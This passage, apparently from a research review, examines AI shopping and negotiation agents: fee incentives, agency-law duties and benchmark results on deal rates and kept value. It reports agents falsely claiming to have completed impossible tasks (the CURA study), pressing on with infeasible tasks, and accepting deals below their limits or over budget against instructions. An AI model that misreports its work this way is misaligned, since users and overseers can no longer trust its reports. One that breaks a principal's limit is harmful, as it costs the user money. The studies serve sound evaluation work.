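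Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, created 1,036 such tasks by removing a tool that every successful attempt had needed, for example the payment tool. They told nine models to judge first whether each task was possible and to reply with a stop signal if it was not. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead least often, in 23.5 per cent of cases, and a small Qwen model most often, in 73.9 per cent. On customer-service tasks for shops and airlines, the rates ranged from 25 to 99 per cent. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate from 54.6 to 17.5 per cent. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that about 6 per cent of the tasks might have been possible, which is too few to explain most of these errors.

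An agent that attempts an impossible task may also falsely report success. In *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, a preliminary check rejected 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. The agent attempted the other seven and falsely claimed to have finished each one. When the check ran out of turns before reaching a decision, it classified the task as possible. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a milder case, in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, decades before YouTube existed. It sorted the videos by date and kept scrolling.

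None of these agents was bargaining, and the studies did not test whether rewards for completion had caused the persistence. An agent may also go ahead because it has misjudged what is possible, rather than because of a tendency to finish tasks. Still, a shopping agent with a firm limit of $500 faces an impossible task if every seller wants at least $600. Unlike an agent with a missing tool, it can complete the purchase by paying too much, and the order confirmation will look like success.

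## Who earns money when an agent completes a purchase, and what the agent owes its user

When an agent overspends to complete a purchase, the company that runs it may earn money. In effect, the agent serves that company as well as the user. The company writes the agent's standing instructions, decides which sellers it can reach and how long it can haggle, and sometimes trains the model. The model receives no money, so the company's fee can affect a negotiation only if people at the company let it influence these choices.

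### What each kind of fee rewards

Suppose the buyer from the car example, who should pay no more than $12,400, sends an AI agent to a dealer who is asking $13,000. The company that runs the agent might charge her $20 a month, charge the dealer 4 per cent of the price, or take 20 per cent of what the agent saves her. The table gives the company's income under each scheme, with two ways of measuring the saving.

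| Result | Buyer's gain before fees | Subscription | 4% of the price, from the dealer | 20% of the saving on $13,000 | 20% of the gain over walking away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $0 | $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Purchase at $12,700 | −$300 | $20 | $508 | $60 | −$60 |
| Purchase at $12,300 | $100 | $20 | $492 | $140 | $20 |
| Purchase at $11,900 | $500 | $20 | $476 | $220 | $100 |

The dealer's fee is a completion reward, and it is highest for the purchase that hurts the buyer. Lowering the price from $12,700 to $11,900 would save her $800 and cost the company $32, while walking away would cost the company about $500. The takeover banks in Rau's study were in a similar position if their fee was a percentage of the price.

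A provider that charges a subscription may still earn more when its agent completes a purchase, if users judge the service by whether it buys things. Suppose a subscription costs $240 a year, and 80 per cent of users stay for another year after a purchase but only 50 per cent stay after the agent walks away from a deal. Each purchase then brings in an extra 0.3 × $240 = $72 on average, even if the user got a bad price.

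With advertising, a dealer might pay $30 for every buyer the agent contacts, whether or not she buys. This gives the company a reason to favour dealers who pay over cheaper ones who don't, though it doesn't reward closing a sale. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, point out that a shopping agent gives its user a short list, and she never sees the products it left out. She can't tell whether the ranking reflects quality or payment. If a dealer left off the list would have sold her the same car for $11,700, her real alternative was much better than she thought, and an agent that bargains faithfully up to $12,400 will still let her overpay.

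### The starting price for a saving

Taking a share of the savings is the only one of these schemes that pays the company more when the price is lower. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the price from which to measure the saving.

If the starting price is the dealer's $13,000, the company earns $60 from a purchase that leaves the buyer $300 worse off. Even at $12,300, she gains $100 on the car but owes the company $140, so she would have done better not to buy. With this fee, the agent should agree to at most $12,250, since the $150 fee then brings the total to $12,400.

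A higher asking price increases the company's fee without benefiting the buyer. If the dealer had started at $13,800, the same purchase at $11,900 would have earned the company $380 instead of $220. CarEdge calculates its published savings from the highest quote, and a service that billed customers on that measure could earn more by also requesting a quote from a more expensive dealer.

The natural baseline for measuring savings on a supplier contract is what the firm paid last year, but that price can be out of date. Suppose a firm paid $100,000 last year and other suppliers would now charge $88,000. An agent that renews at $94,000 can report a $6,000 saving, and its operator can bill for a share of it, although the firm is paying $6,000 more than it needs to. A fee based only on price also gives the agent a reason to concede on delivery dates or quality.

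Measuring the saving from the buyer's walk-away value, as in the table's last column, solves most of this if the company also pays its share of any loss. The company and the buyer then want the same deals and the same risks. But the company has to know her walk-away value. She could reduce the fee by reporting $12,000 instead of $12,400, and the agent might then refuse a good offer of $12,300. The company could raise the fee by persuading her that similar cars cost $12,900, which would double its income from a purchase at $11,900 and make $12,700 look like a good deal to her. Levitt and Syverson suspected estate agents of something similar.

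### What OpenAI charged, and stopped charging

Actual commercial terms have changed quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from online shops without leaving ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), merchants would pay "a small fee on completed purchases", while users would pay nothing extra. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) described the fee as helpful to OpenAI, which was spending many billions of dollars a year. *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, would pay 4 per cent of each sale from late January 2026.

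This fee was a completion reward for OpenAI. It could have encouraged ChatGPT to promote a purchase but not to bargain badly, because merchants set the prices and ChatGPT did not haggle. OpenAI refunded the fee if the customer returned the product, according to eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*. But it would still keep the fee if someone kept a phone without learning that another shop sold it for less.

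OpenAI then withdrew the feature. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports that checkout moved to merchants' own apps inside ChatGPT or back to their websites. By March 2026, OpenAI had redesigned its shopping service around finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

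On 13 November 2026 OpenAI returned to purchases with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay on other companies' websites. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the service is at first limited to American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, and every purchase requires a security check. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing CNBC, that OpenAI is not taking a cut for now. Its income from the service is therefore closest to the subscription column in the table. But OpenAI could add a fee later, and it expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits they set. A fee on completed purchases would matter more then, because nobody would be reviewing each order.

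OpenAI wrote that the fee merchants paid for Instant Checkout did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But it also wrote that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout. OpenAI said this was for the user's experience, and a quicker checkout is convenient. The ranking would also have steered buyers towards merchants who paid the fee, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason counted.

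A company that earns money from completed purchases has a reason to train its models to complete them, but OpenAI's fee terms are not evidence that it did so. Inquisitr reports that Chaya Nayak, who leads product for payments at OpenAI, said of people who have found something they are excited to buy that "we want to be able to get them through to that endpoint". This is a commercial aim for customers who have already chosen what to buy, and it would be unfair to treat it as a description of how OpenAI scores its models in training.

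Car-buying agents may face a different conflict. CarEdge's chief executive, Zach Shefska, told Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, that the company was also building software for dealerships that would let buyers' agents see a dealer's stock and prices directly. This could help buyers gather quotes faster. But if dealers pay for the software, CarEdge will have customers on both sides of the same negotiation. Shefska's pitch to dealers is that an AI agent brings them a real customer who intends to buy. A dealer would value an agent more if its customers seldom walked away.

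### What a human agent would owe the buyer

Shefska compares AI agents with estate agents, lawyers and financial advisers, who owe their clients legal duties. The standard summary of those duties in the United States is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute published in 2006 and which many judges use as a guide. It defines an agent as a person who acts on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control, with the consent of both.

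The agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything the job covers. He may not work for the other side or take payment from it unless the principal agrees after learning the relevant facts. He must also stay within his authority, follow lawful instructions, and pass on information he knows the principal would want.

Suppose a human agent buys the car for $12,300 and secretly takes $492 from the dealer. He has broken the duty of loyalty even though the buyer gained $100, and she can usually claim the $492 from him. If he pays $12,700 after she told him not to go above $12,400, he has broken the duty of obedience. She may still have to honour the purchase if her words or conduct led the dealer to believe the agent had authority, but she can claim her loss from him.

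None of this forbids completion rewards. An estate agent's commission is lawful because the client knows about it and agrees to it. Disclosure makes such a payment honest but doesn't remove the incentive. If a buyer ticks a box accepting that dealers pay her agent a 4 per cent fee, the agent is as eager to close the deal as if she had never been told. The agent's duty to follow instructions protects her better, but only against deals worse than the limit she set. An agent who pays $12,300, within her limit, when he could have paid $11,900 has still followed his instructions. She would have to prove that he was disloyal or careless, which is hard when she doesn't know what the dealer would have accepted.

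### Whether those duties reach software

Under the Restatement's commentary, a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense and is only a tool of the person who uses it, so any duty would have to fall on the company behind it. A company can be an agent, but it could argue that it only supplies the tool. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that ChatGPT "simply acts as the user's AI agent", much like a personal shopper, but such marketing doesn't settle the question because courts look at what the parties agreed and did rather than at the label.

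An American appeals court recently leaned towards treating the agent as a tool. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop on Amazon for its user, and a judge had blocked the agent from doing so. As Candelon, Andres and Manchon report, the Ninth Circuit vacated that order in August 2026, reasoning that the agent acts only when told to, so "it is the user who 'accesses' Amazon's computers". The ruling concerned access to a website, and the case continues. One could extend its reasoning to conclude that a bad purchase is the user's own mistake, but a court could also accept all of it and still find that the company behind the agent owes its user loyalty.

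It is also uncertain what an agent is authorised to do. The agents in *Project Deal*, Anthropic's office marketplace, had only a general mandate from each employee. *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, a 2026 article for the legal technology trade, asks whether the employees had authorised each deal. The agent that bought the duplicate snowboard had arguably gone beyond its mandate. The article also asks whether the AI provider, the organisation that deploys the agent or the person who wrote its instructions should bear the loss from a bad bargain.

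Anthropic's researchers have suggested borrowing rules from human professions. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), the researchers' September 2026 report on the *Project Swap* experiment says that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers think AI agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

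A duty to get the best price would address deals made at poor prices, which a duty to obey the user's instructions does not. But it would be harder to enforce for a used car than for shares, because a regulator can compare each share trade with publicly quoted prices. Certification avoids that difficulty because examiners can invent negotiations and set both sides' limits. To detect a bias towards closing, they would need to include some negotiations in which the right result is no deal.

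Candelon, Andres and Manchon want a named person to answer for what a system does, so that responsibility isn't lost across a series of individually defensible decisions. Sierra and Meta have announced a Personal Agent Protocol, which Kern's interview describes as a way for businesses to recognise authorised agents. Proof of authorisation may reassure a dealer, but the buyer can't judge from it whether the agent is acting in her interests.

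### Anthropic's question to the lawyers

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how an AI agent should negotiate for someone. Colliander's account of the story attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The uses it had in mind included haggling over goods, disputes with customer service and pay negotiations. Anthropic declined to comment.

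The company was also considering how often an agent should check in with its user during a negotiation, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". It had explored having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story, adds that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other.

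A signed mandate would help ensure that the agent obeys its user, because it would record the user's limit before the bargaining starts. It would help make the agent loyal only if the company also used it to tell the user how the company earns its money.

Closing bias depends more on what Anthropic means by respecting the other side. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to lie to the other side about material facts, but generally allow bluffing about what a client would accept. The client decides whether to settle, and the rules don't require a lawyer to accept less because the other side deserves more. An AI agent that followed these rules could be honest and still refuse any offer. If Anthropic instead trained agents to aim for an outcome that seems fair to everyone, it could teach them to settle for too little.

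*Project Swap* gives a small example. Anthropic had 201 employees exchange books through AI agents. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the rest had to see that everyone else got a book they liked too. 凤凰网 reports that some of the cooperative agents accepted books their users had ranked lower so that nobody would leave with nothing. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, as Colliander notes, so users lost little on average from the cooperative agents' generosity. Many of the employees may have been happy to give up a favourite book for a colleague, but a human agent would have had to ask them first.

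## How often agents close and how much value they keep

The employees in *Project Swap* had ranked the books, so it was clear when an agent had given up a better one. To measure what an agent gave up in a price negotiation, researchers have to set both sides' limits, and it helps if they also control how the other side behaves.

### A counterpart with known rules

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, did both. In their test, TERMS-Bench, a language model negotiates one price with a program that follows set rules. The program has a private price limit, a degree of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. It never offers or accepts a price beyond its limit.

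Each new offer from the program moves part of the way from its last offer towards its limit. Suppose a simulated buyer for the car has a limit of $12,400, has bid $11,500, and moves a fifth of the remaining distance each time. Apart from some random noise, the next two bids will be $11,680 and $11,824. An urgent counterpart takes bigger steps. A counterpart takes smaller steps, especially an aggressive one, if the agent has been making large concessions, so an agent that concedes quickly gets less in return. A separate language model writes the message for each offer but can't change the price.

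Every agent plays the same 1,800 negotiations, 100 for each combination of three conditions and six versions of the counterpart. The first condition has an ordinary bargaining range, the second has the same kind of range but a more urgent counterpart, and the third has no price that suits both sides. The counterpart versions differ in how strongly they react to the agent's offers and in how much their messages reveal about their stance. The agent is the buyer in half of the negotiations and makes the opening offer in half.

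### Deal rate and surplus per deal

In the 1,200 negotiations with a bargaining range, Zhang and colleagues measure surplus as a share of the range and count a failure as zero. An agent's average is then the product of how often it closes and how much it keeps when it does:

average surplus = deal rate × surplus per deal

Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, closed 99.9 per cent of these negotiations and kept 0.523 of the range per deal, an average of 0.522 across all negotiations (0.999 × 0.523). Claude Opus 4.6 closed slightly fewer, 99.3 per cent, but kept 0.699 per deal, an average of 0.694 (0.993 × 0.699). If the range were always $1,000, as in the car example, Doubao would gain its principal $522 on average and Opus would gain $694. Compared with Opus, Doubao would gain about $4 from its higher deal rate and lose about $175 from its worse terms.

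The table gives the results for six of the 13 models. It also includes a simple rule that uses no language model and concedes 30 per cent of the distance to its own limit with each offer. The last column compares each agent with the best policy the researchers could compute for this counterpart.

| Agent | Deal rate | Surplus per deal | Average surplus | Share of the best policy's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
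| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 | 66.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 | 59.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 | 22.2% |
| 30 per cent rule | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 | 42.7% |

By deal rate alone, Doubao would rank first of the 13 models, Opus 4.6 fifth and GLM-5.1 twelfth. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.AI, missed about one in twenty possible deals but got the best terms on the deals it closed. Its average is too close to that of Opus 4.6 to rank one above the other.

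The 30 per cent rule closed deals as often as Doubao, so closing nearly every deal in this test takes neither skill nor particular eagerness. The counterpart keeps moving towards its limit and never walks away from an offer it could accept. An agent that eventually accepts any price within its own limit will therefore almost always get a deal. Real buyers leave for other reasons, such as boredom or finding a better car elsewhere.

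### When no price suits both sides

In the 600 negotiations where no deal could satisfy both sides' limits, twelve of the models never made a deal, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus made one. The counterpart never goes past its own limit, so any agreement had to break the agent's limit. This suggests that even the models that kept the least value would not accept just any terms to close a deal.

The instructions made bad deals easier to reject than they would be for many real agents. They gave the agent its reservation price and told it never to accept anything worse, so it only had to compare two numbers. An agent that puts extra value on agreement could still obey this rule, and its bias would then appear only in deals the rule allows. The test also sets the value of no deal at zero, so the agent never has to work out its principal's alternative or notice that it has changed.

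An agent can also avoid bad deals partly by luck. GLM-5.1 sometimes proposed prices beyond its own limit when no deal was possible, though none of those proposals led to an agreement. Zhang and colleagues separately recorded how often an agent ended hopeless talks itself, rather than continuing until the counterpart left or the rounds ran out. The models differed widely in how often they did this, which the deal rate doesn't measure.

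The ranking barely changed in a more realistic test, in which the researchers gave eleven of the models real products and price histories from Amazon. None of the eleven made a deal where no deal was possible. But all the models date from May 2026 or earlier, and several of their developers have since released stronger ones.

### Are models readier to agree than people?

TERMS-Bench had no human participants. *Talking terms*, by Kirshner, Pan, Wu and Alex Gould (*Decision Sciences*), makes the most direct claim that models are readier than people to close a deal. The researchers had language models play suppliers and retailers negotiating a wholesale price and an order quantity, and compared the results with those of people in an earlier experiment. The models were more inclined to agree, which raised the two sides' combined profit but could also make the split of that profit less equal.

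*AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a summary for the logistics trade, attributes the difference to a "myopic view that any agreement is better than no agreement". That view is correct for a profitable final offer if the negotiator gets nothing without a deal, but wrong if a better offer is still available. The higher combined profit suggests that the models made some good deals that people would have missed. The summary suggests that the models learned this view from training on human feedback, which rewards cooperative behaviour. That explanation fits the earlier evidence on approval training, but comparing models with people can't test it.

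Kirshner and colleagues also found that misleading agents into believing their costs were higher could improve the supplier's results, at the expense of the retailers and total profit. This resembles the earlier example of an owner who gives her agent a higher minimum than her own. It also suggests that the agents could have got better terms but had been settling before they needed to.

Negotiators can get equal results while behaving differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same trading game to 216 people, two language models and a purpose-built program. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values of between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. The players take turns proposing a total of nine swaps, which the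 others can accept or refuse.

With three colours of chip, people achieved 59 per cent of the largest possible joint gain and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent. People mostly proposed swapping roughly equal numbers of chips. The language models' proposals earned the proposer little and sometimes lost the proposer money, and some offered five chips for one. Other copies of the same model usually accepted these proposals. Suppose a player who values red chips at 30 cents each offers five of them for one green chip, which is worth 50 cents to everyone. That player would lose $1, but nobody has a reason to refuse, because five red chips are worth at least 50 cents to anyone.

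The purpose-built program was a Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to what the chips might be worth to the other players and revises them after every reply. It proposed whichever swap had the highest expected gain. Other copies of the agent often refused its proposals because it asked for more than it gave, but it still won 74 to 80 per cent of the possible gain across the versions of the game, more than people or either language model.

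This doesn't prove that a language model should bargain like the program. A refusal in the game used up one turn, but a car buyer who is refused may leave for good. The groups also never played each other, so anything one copy of GPT-4o gave away went to another copy. Its generosity therefore hardly affected the group's total, although it often traded chips early that it later needed for a better swap. Against people or the Bayesian program, the same proposals could have lost GPT-4o much more. Both language models date from 2024, and Qian and colleagues say the causes of the models' behaviour remain unclear. The possible causes they suggest are training on cooperative conversations, caution when there is no feedback on results, and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes.

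People and models also tend to settle on different prices. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded human negotiations over a house with 100 negotiations by each of four small OpenAI models, with the same model on both sides. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The median price among people was $230,000, midway between the two limits. The models' medians ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. Two of the four were $225,000, a price that left the seller no better off than with no sale.

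As buyers, people tended to hold firm and then concede in a short burst, while the models conceded more steadily. Shah and colleagues measured this with an index that is near 0 when concessions are steady and near 1 when they come in a brief burst. Human buyers scored 0.64, and the models scored between 0.01 and 0.39. As sellers, the models scored between 0.56 and 0.74, much closer to the human score of 0.72. Pace alone is a poor guide to how much an agent will give away, because a seller that concedes at a human pace can still end up with a far worse price.

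### Agreement that comes late

In Liang and Xu's supply-contract study, agents nearly always agreed, but not quickly. An agent that wanted agreement above all would take the first acceptable offer. In the study, a buyer and a seller negotiated how many units the buyer would order and how much it would pay in total. Each unit cost the seller 30 and had a retail price of 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would be high or low. They had ten rounds to agree, and each got nothing if they failed.

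Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of the negotiations in the main experiment and achieved 95.4 per cent of the largest possible joint profit, before accounting for delay. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark equilibrium, where the two sides agree in the first or second round.

Liang and Xu told the agents that delay reduced the value of a deal. If each extra round cuts a party's profit by 10 per cent, a deal in the third round is worth 81 per cent of the same deal in the first, and if the cut is 60 per cent, it is worth only 16 per cent. After these deductions, the agents realised 66.2 per cent of the possible profit, compared with 96.4 per cent in theory. Liang and Xu treat the deductions as a stress test, because a real exchange between two programs takes seconds. Without the deductions, the slower models look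 much better.

Across the three companies, the strongest models took the longest, 3.25 rounds on average, and realised 98.9 per cent of the possible profit before deductions. The weakest models took 2.75 rounds and realised 91.0 per cent. They also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest.

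Closing bias would produce quick agreement on bad terms, but these agents also had a harder calculation to do than those in TERMS-Bench. They had the formulas and had been told to reject any contract that lost them money, but to apply that rule they had to work out the expected profit from an order when demand was uncertain.

A commercial version of TERMS-Bench supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues ran 192 negotiations with the agent as a merchant, adding resale values, shipping costs and overheads. GPT-4o-mini had made no below-limit deals when it only had to compare prices, but in this version almost a third of its deals were below its limit. It also failed to reach a deal in 66 per cent of the negotiations, about twice the rate of the other agents. A model that accepts many bad deals and misses many good ones probably can't tell them apart, and training it to refuse more often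 would make it miss more good ones.

A rule that conceded 1 per cent at a time earned $37,111 in total, almost twice GPT-4o-mini's $19,786, although their average profit margins per deal were about the same. An average over completed deals can therefore mislead as badly as a deal rate. Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and made no losing deals.

### Weak bargaining or a taste for agreement

Keeping a small share of the bargaining range is weak evidence of closing bias, because an agent may also keep little if it misjudges the other side or makes a poor opening offer and never recovers. A developer who misidentifies the cause will fix the wrong problem.

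Many studies have a model bargain with a copy of itself, which can hide closing bias completely. If both agents in the car sale value a deal at an extra $600, the seller's agent will go as low as $10,800 and the buyer's as high as $13,000, but the midpoint is still $11,900, the same as without bias. So an even split between two copies isn't evidence that they are unbiased.

A lopsided split between copies of the same model is more informative, because equal eagerness on both sides would not produce it. In Liang and Xu's study, when models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyers took on average 70 per cent of the profit for Alibaba's Qwen models, 50 per cent for Google's and 40 per cent for OpenAI's. Qwen's flagship kept only 27 per cent when it sold to the other companies' flagships. A general tendency to favour agreement should have weakened the Qwen buyers as well. The Qwen models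 seem either to sell poorly or to have learned different habits for the two roles.

The small OpenAI models in the house sale show a similar imbalance. Some sellers revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions, which is a bargaining error whatever the seller wants. Shah and colleagues also varied each side's alternatives and time pressure. With the full description of the house, GPT-4.1-nano's median price was $235,000 and GPT-4o-mini's was $225,000, whether the seller had a strong alternative and little time pressure or a weak alternative and a lot of pressure. Even an agent with closing bias should hold out for more when its alternative improves, but these models hardly used their alternatives.

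Knowing more about the other side doesn't necessarily help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of a Qwen model negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, they gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities. They scored each result from 0 (the value of walking away) to 1 (the agent's ideal contract).

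When neither side had the list, the buyer scored 0.650 on average and the seller 0.446. When only the seller had it, the buyer's score rose to 0.719 and the seller's fell to 0.402. The model's written reasoning showed that it understood the list, but as the seller it used the information to give buyers what they wanted and got little in return. When sellers gave up the car model or interior they preferred, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when buyers gave way instead.

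These averages appear to cover only completed deals. Talks failed 13 per cent of the time without the list and 22 per cent of the time when only the seller had it. If each failure counts as zero, giving only the seller the list hardly changes the buyer's average, from 0.57 to 0.56, and lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. With 100 negotiations in each condition, the rise in failures could be chance. It did not recur when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, though the buyer's gain in completed deals did.

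Both agents' instructions included the sentence "Making a deal is important!" and said to accept any deal better than walking away, so the sellers may have made some of these concessions because they were following instructions. But that sentence was there with and without the list, so it can't by itself explain why the list made sellers do worse. The final price also depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price, which suggests poor bargaining.

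Cosentino and colleagues required each agent, before every offer, to name something it would give and something it wanted in return, but the deals came no closer to the best possible ones. In one exchange, the buyer offered a larger down payment for a better trade-in allowance. The seller then offered free accessories in return for lowering the allowance again, so the two proposals cancelled each other out, although each made sense alone.

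The messages in TERMS-Bench had a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues compared counterparts that followed the same pricing rules but differed in whether their words revealed their stance. All 13 models kept less when the words were informative. The loss was smallest for GPT-5.4, at 0.009 of the range, and largest for Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, at 0.063. It was clearly different from zero for nine models. According to the researchers, agents conceded too much to warm messages and reacted badly to pressure. Conceding to a friendly buyer looks like a wish to please. However, sensitivity to tone can't explain why some models keep so much less than others, because Opus 4.6 had the highest average surplus despite one of the largest losses, and GPT-5.4 kept much less despite the smallest loss.

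The strongest evidence comes from tests that gave agents information they would otherwise have to guess. In one version of TERMS-Bench, the agent received the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, based on the negotiation so far. In another, it received the true values. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the agent's performance and that of their computed best policy each kind of information closed.

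Neither helped GPT-4o-mini much. Even with the true values, 98 per cent of the gap remained. This model also missed almost half of the possible deals, so its main problem is weak bargaining. The smaller model in *Project Deal* likewise got worse prices and closed fewer deals.

For Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, the correct odds closed only 1 per cent of the gap, but with the true values it did better than the computed policy. It could evidently press for good terms when it knew how far the counterpart would go, and it was not generally reluctant to take available money. It had trouble deciding how much to ask for when asking too much might lose the deal.

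The computed policy worked from the same odds as Opus 4.7 and never saw the true values either, but it did much better. Part of its advantage was that it knew the exact rules by which the counterpart accepted, refused or left, which Opus did not. The rest could be due to better calculation, or to Opus putting too much weight on not losing the deal. Closing bias matters most when a deal is at risk, so these results do not rule it out in the strongest models.

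A more direct test would tell the agent the odds, so that misjudging the buyer could not explain its choice. Suppose the buyer has offered $11,800, and the agent knows that a request for $12,200 has a 60 per cent chance of success and will otherwise end the talks. Accepting gains the owner $400, while asking for more gains her $480 on average. An agent that understands this and still accepts may value agreement for its own sake, or it may just dislike gambling.

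Researchers could separate those two by making walking away the safe choice. The agent could take a certain $400 for ending the talks, or stay for a 45 per cent chance of a deal that gains $800, which is worth $360 on average. An agent that dislikes gambling would leave. One that valued any agreement at an extra $600 would stay, because the gamble would then be worth 0.45 × $1,400 = $630. None of these studies offered agents that choice.

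## When agents accept less than walking away is worth, and when they miss good deals

In *TERMS-Bench*, the models almost never accepted a deal below their limit, but they only had to compare one price with that limit. Some recent models did much worse when they had to work out what a deal was worth.

### Five parties and five issues

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) introduces TASMAN, a test of whether agents learn which counterparts to trust. In one game, a delivery company seeking permits for kerbside freight hubs negotiates with a city transport department, a privacy group, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. They have to settle five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. In each round, one party proposes a complete deal, which passes if at least three of the other four accept it. If no deal has passed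 after 15 rounds, each party gets its walk-away value.

One party is a saboteur, secretly instructed to prevent any agreement. Two refusals defeat a proposal, and the saboteur will usually vote no, so any one of the four honest parties can normally block a bad deal by refusing it.

Each honest party has private scores for the options, which can total at most 100, and a walk-away value between 60 and 70. The delivery company's walk-away value is 62. A deal that gives it 10, 11, 8, 27 and 10 points on the five issues is worth 66, which is better than no deal. If the labour terms change to an option worth 2 points instead of 11, the total falls to 57 and the company should refuse. Its agent has all these numbers but must pick out the right five and add them up.

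Each model played 200 games, with copies of itself as all five parties. Two of the models played both with and without reasoning, the extended working some models do before answering. The last column shows the honest parties' average surplus over all games, counting a failure as zero.

| Model | Deal rate | Below-limit share of deals | Average surplus, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 17.46 |
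| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 15.95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% | 8.56 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% | 7.84 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 7.17 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 4.82 |

GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning had the highest deal rate and gained the least for its principals. It made deals in 199 of 200 games, and 135 of those deals (67.8 per cent) were below-limit. With reasoning, 28 of its 191 deals (14.7 per cent) were below-limit.

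These figures also don't measure the risk to any one principal, because a deal counts in this column if even one party accepts less than its walk-away value. If only one of the four honest parties lost out each time, a given principal represented by GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning would have had about a one-in-six chance of a bad deal, rather than two in three.

The instructions gave two of the four honest agents some encouragement to agree. They described each as a "pragmatic deal-maker" that should take a package above its threshold if it included one or two of its favourite options, and should give up some of its own points if necessary to get a deal through. The other two were told to bargain hard and reject packages that were only slightly better than walking away. None of the four was allowed to go below its walk-away value.

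### Spending more than the budget

Buyers also broke simpler limits in an earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhu from the one who led *PieArena*). Nine models bought and sold 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and each model bargained with every other and with itself. Both sides knew the retail price, and the seller also knew an estimated wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20 per cent above the retail price to 20 per cent below the wholesale cost, and was told to accept a deal only if it was within the budget.

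GPT-4o-mini went over budget least often, at a rate of 0.36 per cent. The rates for GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini were between 2 and 3 per cent, while GPT-3.5 reached 6.25 per cent and the small Qwen2.5-7B 11.76 per cent. The same two models also sold below cost most often, Qwen2.5-7B at a rate of 7.91 per cent and GPT-3.5 at 5.75 per cent, compared with 2.14 per cent or less for the others.

Models went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, including when it was below the seller's cost and any sale had to break one side's limit. With the smallest budget, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of selling below cost rose to almost 18.5 per cent. o4-mini also sometimes sold below cost at that budget, though it never did at any other.

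When given large budgets, four of the nine models, all among the weaker ones, sometimes paid more than the retail price. Zhu and colleagues read some of these conversations and found that the seller had often asked early for the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure. Some sellers in Shah and colleagues' house sale made a similar mistake by disclosing their minimum.

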